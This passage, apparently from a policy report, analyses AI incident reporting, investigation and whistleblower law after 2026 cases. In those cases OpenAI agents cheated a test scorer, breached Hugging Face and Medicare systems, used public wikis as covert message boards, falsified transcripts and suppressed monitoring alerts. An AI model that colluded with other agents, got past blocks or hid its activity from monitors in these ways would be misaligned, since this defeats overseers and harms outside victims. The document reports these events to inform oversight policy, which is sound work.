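OpenAI notified the EU's authorities, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hennis thinks the breach fits the Act's framework, because OpenAI treated it as a security incident and the agents reached a third party's systems. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers it, since it led to no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Fischer and Presta's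 reading seems closer to the Act's wording, though the Commission's seems to fit the rule's purpose better. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may settle the question.

The breach was plainly a control incident under the federal practices, but the agencies published their definition three months later, and a report would have been voluntary. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure also came too late to apply to the breach.

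The rules also differ on a less dramatic case. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Hennis finds that the wiki incident falls short of all four outcomes in the EU's definition. No state law would require a report either. However, the federal agencies' list of examples includes unauthorised contact with outsiders. OpenAI said that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour.

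### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published its proposals in September 2026. The first two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

"Near miss" has two meanings. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), it means an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The federal agencies use it for an event that came close to a breach of control. If agents escape from a test and hurt nobody, that is a near miss in the first sense and a full control incident in the second. If a monitor stops them at the last barrier, it is a near miss in both. Policymakers who agree that companies should report near misses may therefore disagree about whether the term covers harmless escapes or only failed attempts.

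The main argument for including near misses is that they happen more often than disasters, so regulators can learn more from them. A regulator that hears only about harm may receive no reports about loss of control for years and be unable to tell whether companies are careful or lucky. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the breakouts of 2026 all fell below the reporting threshold, the first edition could leave out the year's most important safety events. Hoefer similarly argues that near misses can reveal recurring weaknesses, whereas an accident shows only what failed once.

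Voluntary disclosure has also been patchy. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

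The argument for covering training and internal use rests on where the breakouts have happened. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and recommended a mandatory regime for incidents after deployment. That was a reasonable place to start in March 2025, but sixteen months later OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test, and a regime limited to incidents after deployment would have excluded that breach.

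On paper, the state laws already cover incidents inside the company, and their report forms require a developer to state whether an incident involved internal use. But a frontier model is defined as one that has already used more than 10^26 computing operations in training, so a model partway through its first run may not yet qualify. The fourth kind of incident also excludes tests designed to provoke deception, which is sensible because companies might stop running these tests if they had to report every one that succeeded. GovAI's second proposal would therefore change American law less than its first, since the harm requirement excludes far more events than the limits on where they happen.

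### The case against

Officials might receive more reports than they can read. California and New York require their offices to review every report a developer submits. In the British AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, agents overstepped in ten of 122 runs. At that rate, a developer that did 10,000 such runs a year would have about 820 events to report, or 16 a week. Those tests were unusually permissive, so the true figure should be much lower. At a tenth of the rate, it would be about 80 a year, which a small team could handle for a few companies.

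The number of reports also depends on what counts as one event. The Hugging Face case could produce one report or 700. Requiring one report for each series of connected events would remove much of the burden.

Vague definitions are a harder problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The federal definitions of October 2026 help, but they depend on the words "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable". If a firewall blocks an AI agent from opening a forbidden website, one company might log a near miss and another might log normal operation of the firewall. The agencies recommend that each organisation set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until they finish that work, a regulator can't fairly compare companies' counts.

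A duty to report near misses could reward carelessness, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses and look worse than a competitor that monitors less. Reports can also hurt the company that writes them. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and frankly. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

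These objections count against treating every near miss as an emergency, but they are much weaker against a rule with two deadlines. A developer could have 72 hours to report any breach of control that reaches an outsider's systems, copies a model's weights or disables monitoring, whether or not it hurts anyone. Those criteria are fairly concrete, and a company would know when an incident met one. All three states already require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and developers could report lesser near misses there.

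A slower summary would suit control failures better than misuse. A pattern of AI agents probing the same weak barrier is still informative after three months, but the name of a customer who is trying to make a nerve agent should reach the police within hours. The 24-hour rule in the state laws applies only when the event is already a critical safety incident, so it doesn't cover an attempt that falls short of that definition.

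### When the clock starts, and for whom

Even with a good trigger, a company can't report promptly if it doesn't know what its agents have done. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by days at most. Only better monitoring would have shortened it much, and reporting laws can encourage monitoring only indirectly.

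In the Australian case, OpenAI took a month to tell the government after discovering that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and it did so by email to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. A reasonable-belief test addresses this kind of delay. Under California's wording, a company can argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its engineers are sure, whereas the New York and Illinois laws start the clock once the facts support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. All three laws let a developer amend its report later, so an early report need not be complete.

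The duty to report also falls on few organisations. In the American laws it binds the model's developer, so Hugging Face had no duty to report that agents had attacked it, and neither would an outside laboratory whose test went wrong. The EU extends the duty slightly further, to organisations that use high-risk systems, which must report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities. Victims will often notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did, so an office that takes these reports should make it easy for victims to file them. The state laws let members of the public use the same reporting mechanism, but officials may choose whether to review the public's reports.

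Matias and Zhang point to a larger gap. A company that releases a model's weights for anybody to run can't see what happens on other people's computers, so no developer can report it. This gap exists for both dangers, because a poisoner and a runaway agent can each use a freely available model. Matias and Zhang argue that the duty to report should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They also argue that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to the danger of an agent, which depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it works. However, the wider duty would be expensive to enforce and would apply to thousands of companies instead of a handful.

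### Ways to widen the trigger

New York may not need a new statute to get more information. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) reproduces a clause that lets the state's new office consider more reporting requirements by rule, where they would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use this clause to require summaries of near misses. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the legislature had just replaced a wider definition with a narrower one.

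A federal standard could also replace the state rules. Each of the three laws lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet it violates state law, so even nonbinding federal guidance could bind the companies that opt in. The October practices are a doubtful candidate because, for mandatory reports, they mostly refer companies back to their existing legal duties. The process Emil Michael is designing could be a better candidate if it sets firm deadlines.

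Letting developers follow a federal standard instead of state reporting rules would spare them from sending several versions of the same report in the same week, but they would have little reason to choose a federal standard that made them report more. States could also lose information. New York requires companies that report under the federal standard to send the state copies at the same time, but California's law has no such requirement, so its emergency office might learn of an incident only if the federal government passed the report on.

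## Investigating a report and passing on the lessons

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox of the Australian government about an incident 84 days earlier, on 18 June. One of its agents, while researching public spending on medicines, had got round a block on Medicare's statistics portal and opened files that were not public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

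The Australian government was also slow to pass on OpenAI's notice, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows from emails tabled in parliament. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and then had to validate the message, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but even if it had given notice promptly, the government's process would have added more than a week.

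An agency that receives such a notice has seven things to do, and few governments have the staff and powers for all of them.

| Task | Staff and powers needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the event | Forensic analysts with access to the victim's systems | Most governments for their own networks; private victims usually have to cooperate |
| Identify the system responsible | Analysts who can compare evidence from several companies, and a power to demand developers' records | The EU for large model providers; elsewhere mainly police who suspect a crime |
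| Secure the records | Engineers who know which logs exist, and a power to make companies keep them | Mainly courts and police, case by case |
| Warn those affected | Staff on duty day and night who may pass on company information | Cybersecurity agencies, for ordinary hacks |
| Find the cause | Machine-learning researchers with access to the model, its training records and the people who built it | The EU on paper; Britain and the US by agreement |
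| Check the repair | Testers, and a power to demand a repair plan | The EU in part; Australia has promised a regulator |
| Share the lesson | Editors who can remove secrets, and a right to publish | California, through an anonymised yearly summary |

### Who did it, and what else might do it

OpenAI told the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had opened the files, so the government did not have to trace the source. It could then examine its own portal with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would also cover why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

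Hugging Face had a harder job. When it disclosed the July attack, it had already gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous AI agent was behind them, but it could not name the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

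The safeguards on commercial AI models blocked the company's analysis of the logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines. A government forensic team could meet the same refusals, so it should arrange access to models without those restrictions before it needs them.

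The two companies solved the case by comparing evidence. OpenAI says its responders were following up a 19 July alert when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the same account in its own investigation. A government office that took reports from both victims and developers could make such comparisons routinely, if both sent it their evidence.

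GovAI recommends more reliable attribution of agents. One way would be for agents to carry an identifier that the websites they visit can read. That might have worked for the Medicare agent, which began with an ordinary visit to a public site. It would help much less against agents that use stolen credentials and route their traffic through other people's computers, as those at Hugging Face did.

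After people carry out an attack with a model's help, investigators most urgently need to identify them, because they may strike again. Knowing the developer's name is only a step towards finding the account holder. Investigators then need to obtain payment details, login records and conversations without alerting the suspect. After a control failure, once officials know which developer is responsible, they most urgently need to find out whether other copies of the model, or other models, have the same fault.

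OpenAI had trouble answering this about its own systems. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI reported that the whole family of models was shut down by 23 July, and it stopped training and running derivative models on 25 July. On 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the attack, it shut down a saved version it had overlooked.

By then the problem had also reached another internal model. On 19 July, its agents found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. An investigator who examined only the model that led the Hugging Face attack would have missed this. Agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards, so an investigator may have to ask every developer the same question, and only a government can compel them all to answer.

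### Records that expire, and records that agents falsify

Organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security firm Mitiga. If Medicare's portal followed that practice, its logs of 18 June would have expired on 16 September, six days after OpenAI's email. The article says Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, by which time a victim's logs could easily have expired.

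A victim's logs are valuable partly because the agent doesn't write them, while the developer's own records are less safe from tampering. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, by appearing to run one command while actually running another. These were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. Records of what AI agents do need to be protected from changes by the agents, much as an aircraft's flight recorder is protected from changes by the crew.

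The model itself is also evidence. METR could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. That was sensible containment, but it kept outsiders from testing what the model would do in the same situation.

In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov reports the workshop's finding that incidents can be hard to reproduce because AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions. It also reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each control part of the technical record, so participants wanted contracts that include audit rights and commitments on evidence. MeriTalk adds that participants saw a conflict between preserving prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

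GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve. This is a smaller privacy problem for loss of control than for misuse. Records of agents in training and testing contain little customer data, so a law could require developers to keep them for years. Evidence of misuse is in customers' conversations, and keeping all of those for years would be a large intrusion to catch very few people. Developers could instead keep only the records of accounts that their own monitoring has flagged.

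Article 73 of the EU's AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. A similar rule for frontier models would need an exception for emergencies, because a developer might have to alter the system at once to stop a runaway agent.

### Warning people before the facts are certain

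OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered 50 petabytes of data and used AI to flag material for people to examine. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive in early September, a week before the company sent its notice.

On 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Two days later, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would alert those affected once it was confident that an incident had occurred. He committed to no deadline and said he was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He added that some governments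 want a thorough analysis first, while others want to be told immediately.

This difference is easy to resolve with two notices, a short early one and a full one later. Early notices will include false alarms, because a review of 50 petabytes will flag many things that turn out to be harmless. But the victim is often better placed than the developer to check. Medicare's staff could have saved their own logs and searched them for the agent while OpenAI was still studying its side.

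The federal practices of October 2026 give little guidance on what organisations should do after receiving such a warning. By TechRadar's count, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and about half of the cases reached an outside party.

The order of warnings may have to be different for a weapons attack. If a customer has useful instructions for a nerve agent, the police should hear first, because a public warning could prompt the customer to hurry or disappear. Hospitals may need to know soon afterwards so that they can prepare antidotes.

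### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate how its agents had behaved. The researchers planned to spend two days on its premises but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back, partly to give them fuller data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

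The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had the transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

They found that the attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Many agents had been given hacking tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. These agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they solved each task, so they worked together on ways to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents already established on the message board, over 90% quickly joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Others who run similar tests could learn from this to check that every task has a solution and that agents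 can't communicate with one another.

OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. These did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread or whether the planned repairs would help. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR says it noted in the report any redaction that was important to its conclusions.

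There was also far too much for three people to read. They handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that they caught late, and it often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have. A government team would need AI help too, and should probably get it from a developer that isn't under investigation.

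METR also acknowledges knowing that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It says this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI's own technical report covers part of what METR could not. Its most damaging disclosure concerns 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged the agents. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this disclosure. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but METR had no mandate to check the report and did not see it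 before publication.

METR had already described a full inquiry, in which investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Because that could take weeks or months, METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts sooner.

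### What air-accident investigators have

GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The obvious standard for them is the "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" that a reader asked for in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it has no rules of its own to defend.

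The NTSB can subpoena records, decides which questions to ask and controls what it publishes. It also depends heavily on engineers lent by the manufacturer and the airline, which normally become parties to the investigation. These engineers work under the board's direction, so an investigation can be independent even when it uses the company's own experts. METR's team relied on OpenAI's staff in much the same way, but OpenAI helped to choose the questions, selected the data and had the right to redact.

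A full investigation by the board often takes more than a year, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. The board can issue urgent recommendations earlier, and these would matter more for AI. Airliner crashes are also public, while an AI investigator might first have to find out that an incident had happened.

The NTSB leads the investigation of a plane crash unless the crash appears to be a deliberate crime, in which case the FBI takes over. An AI investigation could start the same way, with one team preserving evidence for both safety and criminal investigators, and pass to the police if a person turns out to have directed the agent. If the police handled every case, other developers would have to wait longer to learn from it, because criminal investigators normally keep their findings secret until trial.

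In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory powers. The EU comes closer to having the necessary investigative powers today, but GovAI notes that its reporting rules don't require an independent outside investigation. Britain may gain them through its new National Agentic Security Unit, though ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* relayed an earlier warning that the technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents.

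### Australia's 18 recommendations

Australia ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that a new regulator will be able to evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, and that developers will have to report breaches and other harms within a set time. The government has not said how long they will have.

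Accepting a recommendation is some way short of passing a law. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, describes several of the commitments as promises to consider a measure. Among them are six duties for AI companies:

- maintaining safety controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identifying and managing serious risks
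- promptly notifying the government of incidents
- allowing independent assessments of models
- publishing safety frameworks
- responding to changes in standards and rules

None of the six is a duty to preserve records, though the Medicare case came close to showing why one is necessary.

The review also proposed that officials consider a separate criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The new offence would give police a reason to use their powers to seize evidence. It could also lead a developer's lawyers to advise engineers to write down as little as possible.

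### Protecting companies that report early

The Australian review apparently anticipated this problem, since companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. GovAI similarly proposes piloting a safe harbour for candid, early reports. Aviation has the best-known precedent, a confidential system that NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976.

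The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. If the FAA learns of a reported violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty, provided the person filed the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no recent violations. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

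Those conditions would give mixed results for the events of 2026. OpenAI would get no protection over Medicare, because it took about a month to report what it had found. The Hugging Face attack was a real intrusion, closer to an accident than to a near miss. But protection would have been available for OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of a server inside its own network. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the maker the next day, as is customary in security. It had no similar custom to follow for agents that collaborated to break their limits. A protected report on that behaviour might have prompted questions before the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

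The comparison is weaker on anonymity. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and most readers could guess which one had lost control of 1,200 agents. An employee who reports a danger at work is more like the pilot than the company is. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a better model for companies. Under it, the FAA normally forgoes penalties if an airline discloses a violation promptly, before the agency finds out, and agrees on a lasting fix. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other reporting systems to argue for combining mandatory and voluntary reports, and a safe harbour would fit such a mixture.

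A safe harbour for reporting misuse would have a different purpose. A developer that reports a customer who wants to poison people is more like a bank that reports suspected money laundering. It mainly needs protection from being sued by the customer, which American law already gives banks. A developer that reports a control failure is reporting on itself, so the protection has to cover its own mistakes. That protection should not extend to liability for harm to victims, who would otherwise have to bear the losses themselves.

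### Checking the repair and spreading the lesson

OpenAI's first repair shows why someone else should check a company's fixes. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised server, removed a shared password and blocked the routes that the agents had used. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents used another flaw they had found to reach the public internet again through the rebuilt server.

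GovAI's last recommendation is to make developers write plans to fix failures, check whether they carry them out, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. A regulator could also test whether the fixes work. OpenAI claims, for example, that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An outsider could test this by running the saved transcripts through the monitor. A better test would use new situations, since a fix that catches only the July attack would be of limited use against agents that look for other routes.

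Testers can check a repair made after misuse by retrying the attacker's method, and variations on it, to see whether the model still helps. They don't have to find out how training produced the behavior, which is the hard part after a control failure and which METR's terms excluded.

Lessons that are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, must be shared privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. How companies use the agreement in practice is unclear.

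When OpenAI's agents exceed their limits, the company lets the affected organisations decide whether to be named. If they choose not to be, it publishes a general account. That should be enough for other developers, who need to know what the agents did and why the controls failed more than who was affected. But the EU's rules do not require developers to share these lessons routinely, and NIST has set no deadline for the incident guidance it has planned since its workshop.

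## Protecting employees who report danger

A developer's staff see much that evaluators, victims and officials can't. This matters most for loss of control, because only an insider is likely to notice that an agent on the developer's computers has switched off an alert. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

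OpenAI disclosed that itself, but when a company is less forthcoming, even legal powers may not reveal much. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoena with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Either way, an employee could tell investigators which records to ask for.

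In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The law determines whether such employees can safely take their warnings to someone else.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, putting nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the letter complained that broad confidentiality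 agreements kept staff silent, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected people who reported crimes and other violations, while many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no violation.

California has since addressed the first complaint for some employees by banning contracts that stop them from warning officials. Legislators have made less progress on the second. The letter also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed, and American law still offers AI employees little protection if they do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His resignation changed the political debate, but public resignations don't give officials logs to examine.

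### What California, Europe and Congress offer

SB 53 protects an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which excludes contractors and most engineers. It also seems to exclude the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who may see as much as the safety staff do. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

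A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The danger must be on the same catastrophic scale as in the rest of the law. The whistleblower chapter is broader than the reporting duty in one respect. According to the text in AGORA, it applies to any general-purpose model a frontier developer works on, so it covers a model still in its first training run.

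The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the employee who reported, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses.

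SB 53's remedies are fairly strong because they make retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, a covered employee need only show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. However, the act sets no fine for retaliation, since its $1 million penalty applies to other violations.

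The EU protects far more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it covers nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act or very probably will. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to justify how it treated them.

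The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before this protection began. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the sender can read replies and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco can use it too, but she would struggle to enforce European employment law against an American employer.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still a bill, would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let somebody steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger.

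| | California SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they must reasonably believe | That there is a danger of catastrophic size, or a breach of SB 53 | That there is an actual or likely breach of the AI Act | That there is a security lapse, a breach of federal law or an unanswered serious danger |
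| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Congress, the Justice Department, their own managers |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement and double back pay |

The bill has bipartisan sponsors and the support of 22 advocacy groups, but it has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that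 it was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had not settled the final defence bill by 1 December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses and must be reintroduced.

### A weapons tester and a server engineer

Suppose two employees of a large AI developer in San Francisco each find something alarming in March 2027. One tests models for chemical risks and discovers that a model due for release in a week gives expert instructions for making a nerve agent, including steps that are not public. Her managers refuse to delay the release. The other maintains the company's servers and discovers that an internal AI agent has been deleting alerts about its own activity for a month. In his case, nobody has been hurt, the company has broken no law, and his managers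 say they will look into it after the launch.

The tester has a strong case for protection. SB 53 covers her job, and a nerve agent could easily kill more than 50 people. If she worked in Paris, she could argue that the release would breach the developer's duty under the AI Act to reduce serious risks. The federal bill would also protect her, because her managers know about a specific danger and have declined to act.

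Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU whistleblower directive would protect a server engineer who reported deleted alerts. SB 53 would not cover him because his job is not about safety incidents. Even on the safety team, he would have to connect the deleted alerts to a material risk of mass death or enormous damage. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but only for reports of legal violations. The EU directive also requires a breach of law, and the AI Act may not apply to a model that only the developer's staff use.

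His claim could still succeed in California if the company had promised in its published safety framework to investigate any tampering with monitoring at once. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the managers' delay would be a violation, and he could report it under the general law. His protection would therefore depend on how much the company had promised, and a developer with a vague framework gives its staff fewer violations to report.

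The federal bill would give the engineer the best chance of protection, but no guarantee. Federal employees already have a similar danger test, under which courts ask how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. The weapons tester can answer all three questions. The engineer can say that the worst outcome would be very serious, but experts disagree about its likelihood and nobody knows its timing. Sayidali and colleagues are right that this test is better than SB 53's and doesn't require a catastrophe before someone speaks, but it still favours dangers that people already understand.

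A few existing laws offer some protection to employees who report danger. New York has protected private-sector workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety since 2022, even when no law is broken. Its attorney general has also opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Britain's law covers workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered, which matters because Google DeepMind is based in London. American companies with federal contracts may not retaliate against staff who report a substantial and specific danger. The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) explains how Congress extended that protection from defence contractors to all government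 contractors. The protection might apply at several frontier developers, but it is unclear whether the danger has to relate to the contract.

Legislators could close the gap by protecting any report of a control incident, as federal agencies defined the term in October 2026, and any report that an agent tried to disable monitoring. They would not have to decide how dangerous such agents are, and the server engineer would only have to show what the agent did.

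### Evidence from finance, nuclear power and aviation

The best figures on whistleblowing come from finance. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result.

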